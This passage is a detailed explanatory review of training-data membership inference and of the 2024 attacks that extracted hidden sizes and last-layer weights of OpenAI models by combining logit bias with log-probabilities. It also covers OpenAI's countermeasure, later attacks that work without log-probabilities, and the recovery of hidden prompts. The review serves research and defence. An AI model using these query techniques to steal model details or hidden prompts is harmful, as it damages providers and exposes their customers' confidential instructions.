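The sum covers only those tokens, and E is the number of them. Shi and colleagues set K to 20, so for a text of ten tokens the score is the average of the two lowest log-probabilities. If these are -5 and -7, the score is -6. A text with a score of -10 would be less likely to have come from the training data.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiMIA, Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five open models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

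Shi and colleagues also applied the method to text-davinci-003, while OpenAI still allowed prompt scoring on it. They chose a threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, on which the method's AUC was 0.88. They then scored 100 excerpts from each of 100 books in Books3, a collection that contains copyrighted works. For nearly 90% of the books, the method flagged more than half of the excerpts. They called this strong evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on such books.

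That evidence is weaker than it looks because of how the threshold was chosen. The books in the first group were older and more famous than those in the second. A test can separate two such groups partly by age, since newer books mention newer things, which are harder for the model to predict. The Books3 titles were older too, so the test may have flagged some of them because of their age.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that this problem affected earlier successes more widely. WikiMIA, for example, compares articles from before 2017 with articles about events after 2022. Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates by testing the Pythia models on the Pile, the public collection used to train them, which has separate training and test parts. With full access to the probabilities, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.52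 on the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The best of the five methods tested reached 0.56. Program code was the exception, with AUCs of up to about 0.7.

They gave two main explanations. The first is that developers usually train a model on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, so a single text leaves little trace. The second is that the boundary between seen and unseen text is blurred. In the average unseen Wikipedia text, about a third of the seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data. Changing a few words in a training text was enough to make the tests classify it as unseen, often with higher confidence than texts that really were unseen.

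More powerful methods have improved on this only moderately. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known tests, in which the tester trains many reference models and compares the target model with them. The test worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but in practical settings the AUC stayed below 0.7. Someone investigating a commercial model could hardly afford to train such reference models, even with the necessary data.

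Results are better when the tester has many texts from the same source. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined the scores of many passages and could then detect whole documents and collections in the training data. Suppose training texts score higher than unseen ones by a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference is too small to detect in one text, but averaged over 1,000 independent texts it is about three times the standard error. A newspaper with a large archive could therefore have a usable test even though a writer with a single essay has none, provided that the model's API returns the log-probabilities.

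The methods of 2026 need at least as much access. *Gap-K%* (2026) assumes that the tester can see the model's logits and token probabilities. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob that compares each token's log-probability with the mean and spread of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API did not return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary even in 2023. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* uses gradients, which a tester can compute only with the weights. The older methods still do poorly on ordinary prose. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports scores of 50 to 58 for Min-K% on Wikipedia text, apparently AUC multiplied by 100.

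In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a method that needs only a model's text output. They gave the model the first half of a text and asked it to reconstruct the rest, usually 50 times, then measured how much of the real second half appeared in the model's versions as matching runs of words. Here are some of their AUCs, with Min-K% Prob for comparison where the model's probabilities were available.

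| Texts | Model | Text only | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous books and books published after 2023 | GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.91 | not available |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024 | LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.83 | not available |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.58 |
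| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | GPT-4o | 0.55 | not available |
| Data used and not used for fine-tuning | TÜLU 65B | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Surprisingly, the text-only method beat Min-K% Prob on the articles that appeared in two versions. On most of the data, it also did much better than an earlier text-only method, which asks the model to pick the original passage from among paraphrases. Sampling more reconstructions improved the results, but 50 reconstructions use about 50 times as many tokens as the text contains.

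The drop for GPT-4o from 0.83 to 0.55 suggests that much of the higher figure came from differences in topic and date. The two-version test is also harder because both versions share many sentences that the model may have seen, so 0.55 may understate what the method can do. But at 0.55, the test ranks the two texts in the wrong order in 45% of pairs, so a publisher could not use it to show that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on a particular article.

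## How two 2024 papers extracted hidden model details through an API

In March 2024 two groups of researchers showed that they could uncover secret parts of commercial models by using log-probabilities and logit bias together. Carlini and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently described the same weakness and used it to estimate the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model OpenAI was selling at the time.

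Researchers call this kind of attack model stealing. An attacker can train a new model on an existing model's answers until it performs about as well, but this doesn't reveal the original's weights. The attacks in these two papers extracted exact facts about the weights. Companies had stopped publishing even basic facts of this kind. For example, OpenAI left GPT-4's size and architecture out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety.

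Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of the time.

### Why logits reveal the hidden size

A language model computes its logits in two stages. All the layers except the last turn the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer then turns the hidden vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

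z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector and z is the list of logits. W is a matrix of weights with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Each row has h weights, one for each entry in the hidden vector, and h is called the hidden size. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of the hidden vector by the matching weight in the token's row and adds up the results. This step is linear, so doubling the hidden vector doubles every logit, and adding two hidden vectors adds their logits.

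The hidden size is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. Each model computes 32,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

For example, a toy model with three tokens and a hidden size of 2 might have the weights (1, 0) for "Canberra", (0, 1) for "Sydney" and (2, -3) for "Melbourne".

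| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector (secret) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Logit of Canberra | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Logit of Sydney | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit of Melbourne | 0 | -1 | 5 |

The logits for the third prompt are three times those for the first minus five times those for the second. An outsider who had seen the first two columns, and only the 4 and the 1 of the third, could have worked out the 5. Every column from a new prompt will also be a combination of the first two, so the number of independent columns stays at 2, which is the hidden size.

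The same holds at full scale. If an attacker collects the logits for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q, the number of its independent columns, can't be larger than h, because each column is computed from only h numbers. It equals h if the attacker sends at least h prompts that are different enough from one another and W has no redundant columns. Carlini and colleagues considered both conditions very likely to hold with random prompts.

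Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, although they lack the logits' overall level. The attacker subtracts each column's average from its entries, which removes the level and leaves a matrix whose rank is still at most h.

In practice the attacker can't simply count independent columns, because rounding errors make every column differ slightly from any combination of the others, so all of them look independent. Both teams used singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds perpendicular directions for a collection of vectors and measures how strongly the collection extends along each one. These measurements are called singular values, and they are much larger for the h real directions than for those created by rounding. To find h, the attacker sorts the values and looks for the largest drop, measured as a ratio between neighbours.

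Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, whose hidden sizes they could check. On a Pythia model with a hidden size of 2,048, they saw no drop in the singular values with 1,024 or 1,536 prompts. With more than 2,048 prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing.

| Open model | True hidden size | Size found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
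| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The method undercounted GPT-2 Small's hidden dimensions because the model uses about a dozen of its 768 so faintly that ordinary rounding hid them. The researchers found this by running the model at higher numerical precision. The method counts only the dimensions a model uses noticeably, which can be slightly fewer than it has. Storing the weights less precisely made no difference for LLaMA 7B, which gave the same hidden size at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

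### Recovering the last layer

The decomposition that reveals h also reveals most of W. It splits Q into three matrices, Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ, where U holds the directions, Σ the singular values, and V the information about individual prompts. Carlini and colleagues proved that

U · Σ = W · G

for some unknown matrix G with h rows and h columns. The attacker knows the left side, and so has the weights of the last layer in scrambled form. To check how good the recovery was on open models, the researchers computed the G that best aligned the extracted matrix with the true one and measured what error remained. The typical error per weight was at most 0.0006. A randomly initialised model would have been off by about 0.02.

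No method that uses only the logits can remove G entirely. In the toy model, doubling all the weights in W and halving every hidden vector would leave the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix S, a model with last layer W · S and hidden vectors S⁻¹ · g(p) produces the same logits as the original, so an outsider can't tell which of the two the company is running.

Real models usually narrow the choice somewhat by normalising the hidden vector (rescaling it to a standard length) just before the last layer. Rotating or reflecting the hidden vectors preserves their length but stretching them does not, so in principle this determines about half of the h² unknown numbers in G. Carlini and colleagues found a procedure for determining them, but it requires solving a system of equations whose size grows with h², and they demonstrated it only on a Pythia model with 14 million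 parameters.

The attack leaves G unknown, but G is much smaller than W. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 1,536, W has about 154 million weights and G has about 2.4 million entries, so the attacker lacks only about 1.5% of the numbers needed to specify the layer.

The extracted logits can also reveal details of the architecture. Many models use a normalisation called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from the hidden vector's entries and so removes one dimension. A constant that the model adds afterwards normally hides this. If the attacker subtracts the average logits over all prompts, the constant disappears and the hidden size appears to drop by one. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in two GPT-3 models, ada and babbage, and concluded that both used LayerNorm. They could not repeat the test on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its data.

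### Getting logits from an API that hides them

All of this assumes that the attacker has the logit of every token, which no company's API returned. But OpenAI's API at the time returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let callers bias up to 300 tokens at once, and those two functions were enough for the attack to work.

The attacker sends a prompt without any bias and notes the most likely token, which serves as the reference token R. The attacker then sends the same prompt with a bias B on four other tokens, large enough to move all four into the top five. R also stays in the top five, because no unbiased token can outrank it.

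Let z be a token's original logit and y the log-probability that the API reports after the bias. A log-probability is the token's logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. If S is that sum after the bias, then for R and for one of the biased tokens, i:

y_R = z_R − log S

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log S

The attacker can't see S, but it is the same in both lines and disappears when the second is subtracted from the first:

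y_R − yᵢ = z_R − zᵢ − B

Moving B to the other side gives the difference between the two original logits:

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

The equation in Carlini and colleagues' paper has −B where this one has +B. That appears to be a sign error, since their own formula for yᵢ leads to +B, as does the corresponding equation in Finlayson and colleagues' paper.

A small example confirms that the bias should be added. Suppose the logits are again 3 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne", and the API lists only the top two tokens, which leaves out "Melbourne". A bias of +4 raises the logit of "Melbourne" to 4, and the API then reports log-probabilities of -0.41 for "Melbourne" and -1.41 for "Canberra". The formula gives -1.41 + 0.41 + 4 = 3, the true difference. Subtracting the bias would give -5, which would wrongly mean that "Melbourne" was likelier than "Canberra" before the bias was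 applied.

The attacker repeats the query with four new tokens each time until the whole vocabulary is covered, which gives every token's logit relative to that of R. Carlini and colleagues found that the recovered logits matched the true ones to about 23 binary digits, or one part in eight million.

In theory each query could yield five logits, because the attacker knows that all the probabilities add up to 1 and so doesn't need a reference token. Both teams worked out this version and found it less reliable. A large bias gives the five listed tokens nearly all the probability, and the calculation then depends on the tiny remainder, which rounding can easily destroy. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, this version needed 0.64 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the simpler method, and gave half as many correct digits.

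They also showed that listing fewer tokens would not have stopped them. Even if an API reports only the most likely token and its probability, and allows no bias except -1, an attacker can lower another token's logit by 1 and see how much more likely the top token becomes. In the three-city example, a bias of -1 on "Sydney" raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.705 to 0.844. From that rise the attacker can calculate that "Sydney" had a probability of 0.259, although the API never listed it. The method needs one query per logit and recovers each logit to only about six binary digits of precision, because a rare token barely affects the top one.

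### What the attack cost on OpenAI's models

If each query reveals four logits, an attacker needs 25,000 queries to get the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens on one prompt. Extracting the whole layer requires at least as many prompts as the hidden size. Babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, so the attack takes at least 1,536 × 25,000, or 38.4 million, queries. Carlini and colleagues give an upper bound of only 4 million for this model. They probably meant 40 million, the bound they give for babbage at the same price of $12.

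Finding only the hidden size h takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens instead of every token in the vocabulary. For babbage-002, this takes about 590,000 queries.

OpenAI charged by the token, so the attack's cost depended on the number of tokens as well as the number of queries. The shortest query has one token of input and one of output, and the chat format of gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens to each query. Prompt scoring would have made the attack cheaper by letting one long query cover many prompts, but OpenAI had removed it a few months earlier. As a partial replacement, Carlini and colleagues put a very large bias on one token, so that the model kept repeating it, and a smaller bias on four others, so that they stayed in the top five. Each repetition made the text one token longer and so served as a new prompt, for which the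 API returned log-probabilities. Ten repetitions per query reduced the average for gpt-3.5-turbo from 2.25 tokens per logit to 0.45.

OpenAI gave the researchers advance permission to attack five of its models. No other company did, so they measured only OpenAI's commercial models, but they also describe Google's PaLM 2 as vulnerable.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
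|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | under $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct. For ada and babbage, the extracted layer also matched the real one almost exactly once the researchers allowed for G. The results for the other three models are less clear. According to the paper's text, both attacks worked on all five models, but the results table marks the full extraction as not carried out on these three, "to preserve security of the weights". Their costs in the last column are therefore best read as projections.

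At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the hidden sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the attack. They said they published the other three sizes because OpenAI had since deprecated those models. That was true of ada and babbage, but OpenAI kept selling babbage-002 until 2026.

The attack would have been harder on a large model than the prices suggest. The bound for extracting the last layer of either GPT-3.5 model is 400 million queries. At 100 queries a second, this would take about 46 days, and a company that limits or monitors its customers' traffic would have a good chance of noticing.

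### An independent estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California started from the same argument. They call the h-dimensional space containing all of a model's possible outputs the model's "image". They also recovered hidden logits by comparing biased tokens with an unbiased reference token. Unlike the other team, they published a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo.

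To get it, they had to work around inconsistent results from OpenAI's API, which could return slightly different log-probabilities for identical queries, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. Combining numbers from different copies would have spoiled the calculation, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. A bias on other tokens shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount, so the difference between the two stays fixed for each copy and identifies which one produced the answer. The attacker can then sort the answers by copy and assemble a complete set from one of them.

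This precaution slows the attack. Two of the five places are taken, so each query yields three logits, and if there are four copies, the attacker also needs about four times as many queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that one complete output with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 133,000 calls, compared with 25,000 from a consistent API. They estimated that the full image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $2,724, or $512 if the API were consistent.

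In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo version 0125. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggested a hidden size in that range. But they guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and errors in the data can only add dimensions. About 500 corrupted outputs would make a model with a hidden size of 4,096 look like one with 4,600.

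The measured drop is better evidence than the guess. Hidden sizes often aren't powers of two. OpenAI had confirmed 1,536 for babbage-002, and two of the four LLaMA sizes are 5,120 and 6,656. A hidden size of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. Even if someone published the number that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues, it might not settle the question, because they had attacked an earlier version of the model.

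Most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about 7 billion for each token. This estimate is rough because the parameter count also depends on the number of layers, which the attack doesn't reveal. They also noted that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

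### The image as a tool for researchers

Finlayson and colleagues considered the image useful in itself, because anyone who has it can obtain new complete outputs cheaply. In the toy model, the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" determined the logit of "Melbourne". In the same way, any 4,096 independent logits in a model with a hidden size of 4,096 determine the other 96,000 or so, so a complete output takes about 800 calls. One team could pay for the image and share it, and other researchers could then obtain probabilities for tokens far outside the top five.

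An image can also serve as a model's signature. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model and tested which images it fitted. It fitted the image of its own checkpoint but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. An outsider could use this to detect changes that a company had not announced:

- If neither the logits nor the image has changed, the company has not updated the model.
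- If the logits have changed but the image has not, the company has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the image has changed too, the company has retrained the last layer, as full fine-tuning does.

This would help with the reproducibility problem that Kapoor and Narayanan raised. It would also help expose a company that sells an open model as its own in breach of the licence, but only if the company hasn't fine-tuned the model, since even slight fine-tuning changes the image. The demonstrations used open checkpoints, where the right answer was known, and Finlayson and colleagues did not report detecting an actual update to a commercial model. OpenAI and Google soon limited the combination of settings the method depends on, so outsiders had little time to try detecting such an update.

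### Why the attack stops at one layer

The attack doesn't reveal most of a model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, whose dimensions are public, the last layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. Someone with only this layer can't run the model, because they lack the layers that turn the prompt into the hidden vector.

With W · G, the attacker can convert any complete set of logits into the hidden vector that produced it, scrambled by the inverse of G. The attacker can't then treat these hidden vectors as the outputs of the previous layer and repeat the procedure, because the method works only on a linear layer, where a combination of hidden vectors gives the same combination of logits. Earlier layers include non-linear steps, such as normalisation and functions that flatten some values and pass others through. Carlini and colleagues explained when they released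 the paper that a single non-linear step is enough to break the attack. After such a step, the outputs no longer have to lie in a space of fewer dimensions, whose size the attacker could find by counting singular values.

Researchers had previously extracted entire networks, but only small ones of a simple type called ReLU networks. They fed in inputs that differed by minute amounts and looked for the points where the output changed slope. Language models accept only whole tokens, so an attacker can't change the input by a minute amount. These models are also far larger, have components that the earlier methods can't handle, and return outputs with limited precision.

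Carlini and colleagues suggested one way to learn more about the last layer. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which allows 16 or 256 different values. Infinitely many matrices differ from W by some G, but only the right one should consist entirely of allowed values. Finding it is extremely hard in general, though possibly not in every case, and they did not try. Their answer to whether someone could extend the attack to a whole model was "Probably not", at least not directly.

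### How much harm the attack could do

Carlini and colleagues wrote that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning the last layer, but they were concerned about what might come later. Most researchers in the field, themselves included, had dismissed exact model stealing as impractical for commercial systems, yet their attack recovered precise weights for a few dollars. They thought the extracted layer might make other attacks on the same model more effective, or show how a company's fine-tuning service changes a model. They left open whether attacks like theirs threaten companies more than distillation does.

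Judging by the two papers, distillation is a greater threat than the extraction of hidden model details. Distillation needs only text and transfers abilities that a competitor can use. Neither team demonstrated a way to use the stolen layer against the model it came from. The hidden size is a trade secret, but it doesn't reveal how to train a better model.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore saw no need for companies to change their APIs. They argued that letting customers check which model they are using did more good than harm, and described the leak as a feature that companies might choose to keep. One of their reasons was that knowing the hidden size doesn't let a competitor fully recover the last layer. This is true of the exact weights, but the other paper had recovered everything except G. They also argued that getting complete outputs cheaply only makes known attacks more efficient,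 such as distillation or the reconstruction of a company's hidden prompt. This is their weakest argument, because a copy learns more from a complete set of probabilities than from a single sampled token. Reducing the number of calls needed to get a complete set from 20,000 to 800 could make distillation worthwhile for someone who could not have afforded it before.

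## What OpenAI and Google changed after the attacks

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack in November 2023, and in December they notified every company they knew to be vulnerable. They then waited the 90 days customary in security research before publishing. Google changed its API after that period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out on 11 March. Both companies limited the use of log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query, which the researchers considered the simplest defence. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias.

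### What callers have seen since March 2024

The paper had suggested rejecting any query that used both logit bias and log-probabilities. OpenAI made a milder change. Its API still accepts such queries and applies the bias when it picks a token, but it reports the log-probabilities it computed before adding the bias.

Developers had to work out OpenAI's change to logit_bias for themselves. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer dated the change to 3 March. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another found that tokens banned with a negative bias now stayed in the list of likely tokens, and that the list could hold 20 tokens instead of five. Someone replying in *Logit_bias not working as expected* gave Carlini and colleagues' paper as the reason. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change prominently, since a developer in a later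 thread, *Why won’t I see the effects of logit bias in logprobs?*, asked where to find any information about it.

Carlini and colleagues say that Google also limited the combination, but they don't say whether it rejected queries that used both functions or, like OpenAI, separated the two.

OpenAI's change breaks the reference-token method, as the three-city example shows. Suppose again that the API lists the top two tokens and the attacker adds a bias of +4 to "Melbourne". The old API returned -0.41 for "Melbourne" and -1.41 for "Canberra", from which the attacker could calculate the hidden logit. The new API returns -0.35 for "Canberra" and -1.35 for "Sydney", exactly as it would without a bias. The bias still makes the model write "Melbourne" about two times in three, but that token's log-probability never appears in the list.

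According to OpenAI's reference page for the chat interface, if the token the model wrote is not among the 20 most likely, the API returns the placeholder -9999 instead of its log-probability. Without this rule, an attacker could bypass the protection by forcing each token in turn with a bias of 100 and reading its original log-probability. The list of the 20 most likely tokens is also fairly safe, because repeating a prompt with different biases always produces the same 20 tokens.

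### How much harder the attack became

An attacker can still learn logits from the text alone. In the example, "Melbourne" overtakes "Canberra" once its bias passes 3, so the two logits must differ by 3. The attacker can find that point by binary search, trying a bias, seeing which token the model writes at temperature 0, and halving the remaining range. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, point out that OpenAI's API still allows this. It also reports the log-probability of the top token, here -0.35, so the attacker can subtract 3 and get -3.35 for "Melbourne". (Their paper adds the bias at this step, which appears to be a slip.)

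Carlini and colleagues also found faster versions of the attack that change the biases of many tokens at once, so each answer gives information about all of them.

| Method | Needs log-probabilities | Queries per logit | Correct binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | yes | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | no | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many tokens at once, first version | no | 5.4 | 15.7 |
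| Many tokens at once, best version | no | 3.7 | 18.0 |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes its attack as ten times cheaper when the attacker can both set a logit bias and see log-probabilities, but according to its table, the attack then needs about 15 times fewer queries. The paper also calculates that any method without log-probabilities would need at least about half as many queries as its best such method, so better algorithms alone won't make the attack as efficient as it was before the change.

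If an attack needs 15 times as many queries, the upper bound on the time to extract the whole last layer of a GPT-3.5 model rises from 46 days to nearly two years at 100 queries a second. OpenAI may well have replaced the model by then. Finding only the hidden size would take about ten weeks instead of about five days.

The price rises at least as steeply. The shortest query to gpt-3.5-turbo uses nine tokens, so at 3.7 queries per logit, each logit takes about 33 tokens, compared with 2.25 when one query reveals four logits. At that rate, finding the model's hidden size would cost about $12,000 instead of $800. The true figure is probably higher, because the attack with log-probabilities could also save tokens by making the model repeat itself, a trick that no longer works.

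Carlini and colleagues did not try the log-probability-free attack on a commercial model. It would probably do worse there than in the table, because its binary search needs the same answer every time near the point where two tokens tie, and OpenAI's API gives slightly different results for identical queries.

OpenAI's change makes the attack expensive, but a rival laboratory could still afford it, though it would gain little from knowing a model's hidden size. Hiding log-probabilities altogether does not stop every leak either. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding errors when software adds a bias can reveal even the logits' overall level, which log-probabilities never contain. The paper also proposes reordering the calculation to prevent this.

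### What the other defences would have cost

Carlini and colleagues listed several alternatives. Most would have cost ordinary customers more.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Report log-probabilities from before the bias (OpenAI's choice) | about 15 times as many queries | no probabilities for tokens outside the top 20 |
| Remove logit bias | stops every version in the paper | no way to ban or favour tokens |
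| Offer only a list of banned tokens | depends on how the API calculates log-probabilities | no way to favour tokens or make small adjustments |
| Add noise to the logits | stops it if there is enough noise | less reliable log-probabilities, possibly worse text |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | stops it if nobody can use many accounts | trouble for anyone who reuses one prompt heavily, and less privacy |
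| Look for suspicious traffic | uncertain, since attackers have often evaded such systems | false alarms |
| Add a non-linear step before the logits | stops it | a slower, more expensive model |
| Add fake dimensions to the last layer | hides the true hidden size | almost none |

Removing logit bias would have been the safest change. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a complete output without it, though Carlini and colleagues suspected that temperature and similar settings might also leak logits. But customers use logit bias to keep a model to a fixed format or block unwanted words, and researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning without training anything.

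Carlini and colleagues say that a list of banned tokens would prevent the attack, but that is true only if the API calculates log-probabilities before it applies the bans. Otherwise an attacker could use a variant of the paper's method with a bias of -1. For example, banning "Sydney" raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.705 to 0.953, so the attacker can calculate the original probability of "Sydney" as 1 − 0.705/0.953 ≈ 0.26.

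The limit per prompt relies on an attacker needing at least as many logits as the hidden size. For a hidden size of 4,096 and five logits per query, the company would have to cap each prompt at about 820 biased queries. It could not base the limit on the real hidden size, because the limit would then reveal that size. Since an attacker can open many accounts, the company would also have to count queries across all customers, which means storing and comparing what everyone sends.

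The architectural fix is the most thorough but the least practical. It puts a non-linear step between two final layers, and the second layer must have more inputs than the vocabulary has tokens. With 100,000 tokens, that layer alone would have more than 10 billion weights, more than all of LLaMA 7B. Finlayson and colleagues mention more efficient designs that also remove the low-rank structure, but a company would have to train a new model to use them.

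A company can also add fake dimensions, which costs much less. It widens the last layer after training and feeds the extra part with faint random noise. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768. The method hides only the model's hidden size, which was the main thing an attacker could have learned about gpt-3.5-turbo for a few hundred dollars.

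OpenAI's choice was reasonable compared with these options. Customers who used only one of the two functions lost nothing, and those who wanted longer lists of log-probabilities benefited. The change hurt the much smaller group that used both functions together.

### What researchers lost

That group included anyone who wanted the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* had explained how to get these by combining the two functions, and an open-source program called openlogprobs did it automatically. With the best method that needs no log-probabilities, getting the full set for one prompt takes about 370,000 calls instead of 25,000. At 100 calls a second, a study of a thousand prompts would take six weeks instead of three days.

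The 20 tokens that remain are enough for many studies. Sneiderman, who wrote a program for checking log-probability data, found in 2026 that the tokens outside GPT-4o mini's top 20 had a combined probability of about 1.15%. This is small enough to ignore when estimating how uncertain a model is about its next word. But a researcher may be unable to tell whether a particular dangerous continuation has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, because either could fall outside the top 20.

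The change made classification more awkward. The developer who dated it had been giving a bias of 100 to a few chosen tokens so that the list would contain only those. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another developer wanted the probabilities of labels such as "Arts" and "Sports" for a headline. If all the labels are in the top 20, the caller can calculate their relative probabilities from the list. With "Sydney" at 0.259 and "Melbourne" at 0.035, for example, "Sydney" gets 88% of their combined probability, the same figure that banning "Canberra" would have produced. But when the model gives one answer most of the probability, variants of that answer and polite openings may push the other labels off the list. The caller then knows only that a missing label is less likely than the last token listed.

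The change also affected research on recovering hidden prompts. A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model instructions that customers can't see, and outsiders may want to steal these instructions or check them for something harmful. In 2023 Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct such a prompt from the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Their method needed the complete distribution, because even the probabilities of very unlikely tokens contain information about the prompt.

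Nazir and colleagues improved on the earlier method by using the low-rank structure of the outputs. For gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,600 probabilities contain the same information as all 100,277, so they could look at many tokens of the reply instead of one. This helped a great deal, probably because some parts of a prompt influence only later parts of the answer. On new prompts of the kind they had trained on, their system recovered 51% of them word for word from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best version of the earlier method. They tested only Llama models, where they could compute every probability themselves. On OpenAI's API, each of those 4,600 values would take several queries, so OpenAI's change protects hidden prompts better than the model's hidden size, although OpenAI did not make it to protect prompts.

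Finlayson and colleagues' method for identifying unannounced updates also became less practical, because collecting a model's image became about 15 times more expensive. They had hoped the method might even reveal LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the weights only in a few directions. An image collected before March 2024 would have stayed useful for checking later outputs only until the company retrained the last layer.

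### Detecting changes with the remaining log-probabilities

Researchers who only need to know that something changed have found a much cheaper method. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the top log-probabilities. Log-probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request together with other people's, so a single comparison proves nothing. They therefore take several samples from each of two periods and proceed as follows:

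1. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from a sample's list, use the lowest value in that list.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
3. Shuffle the samples between the two periods many times and repeat the calculation. If a random division rarely produces so large a difference, the model has probably changed.

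To measure how well this works, they made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. Their method had an average AUC of 0.915, where guessing would give 0.5. A method that tracks a model's score on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compares longer replies reached 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the two highest results overlap, so the difference between them may be partly chance. Testing an API every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies.

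The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had more trouble detecting LoRA because it changed the weights far less in the same number of steps.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

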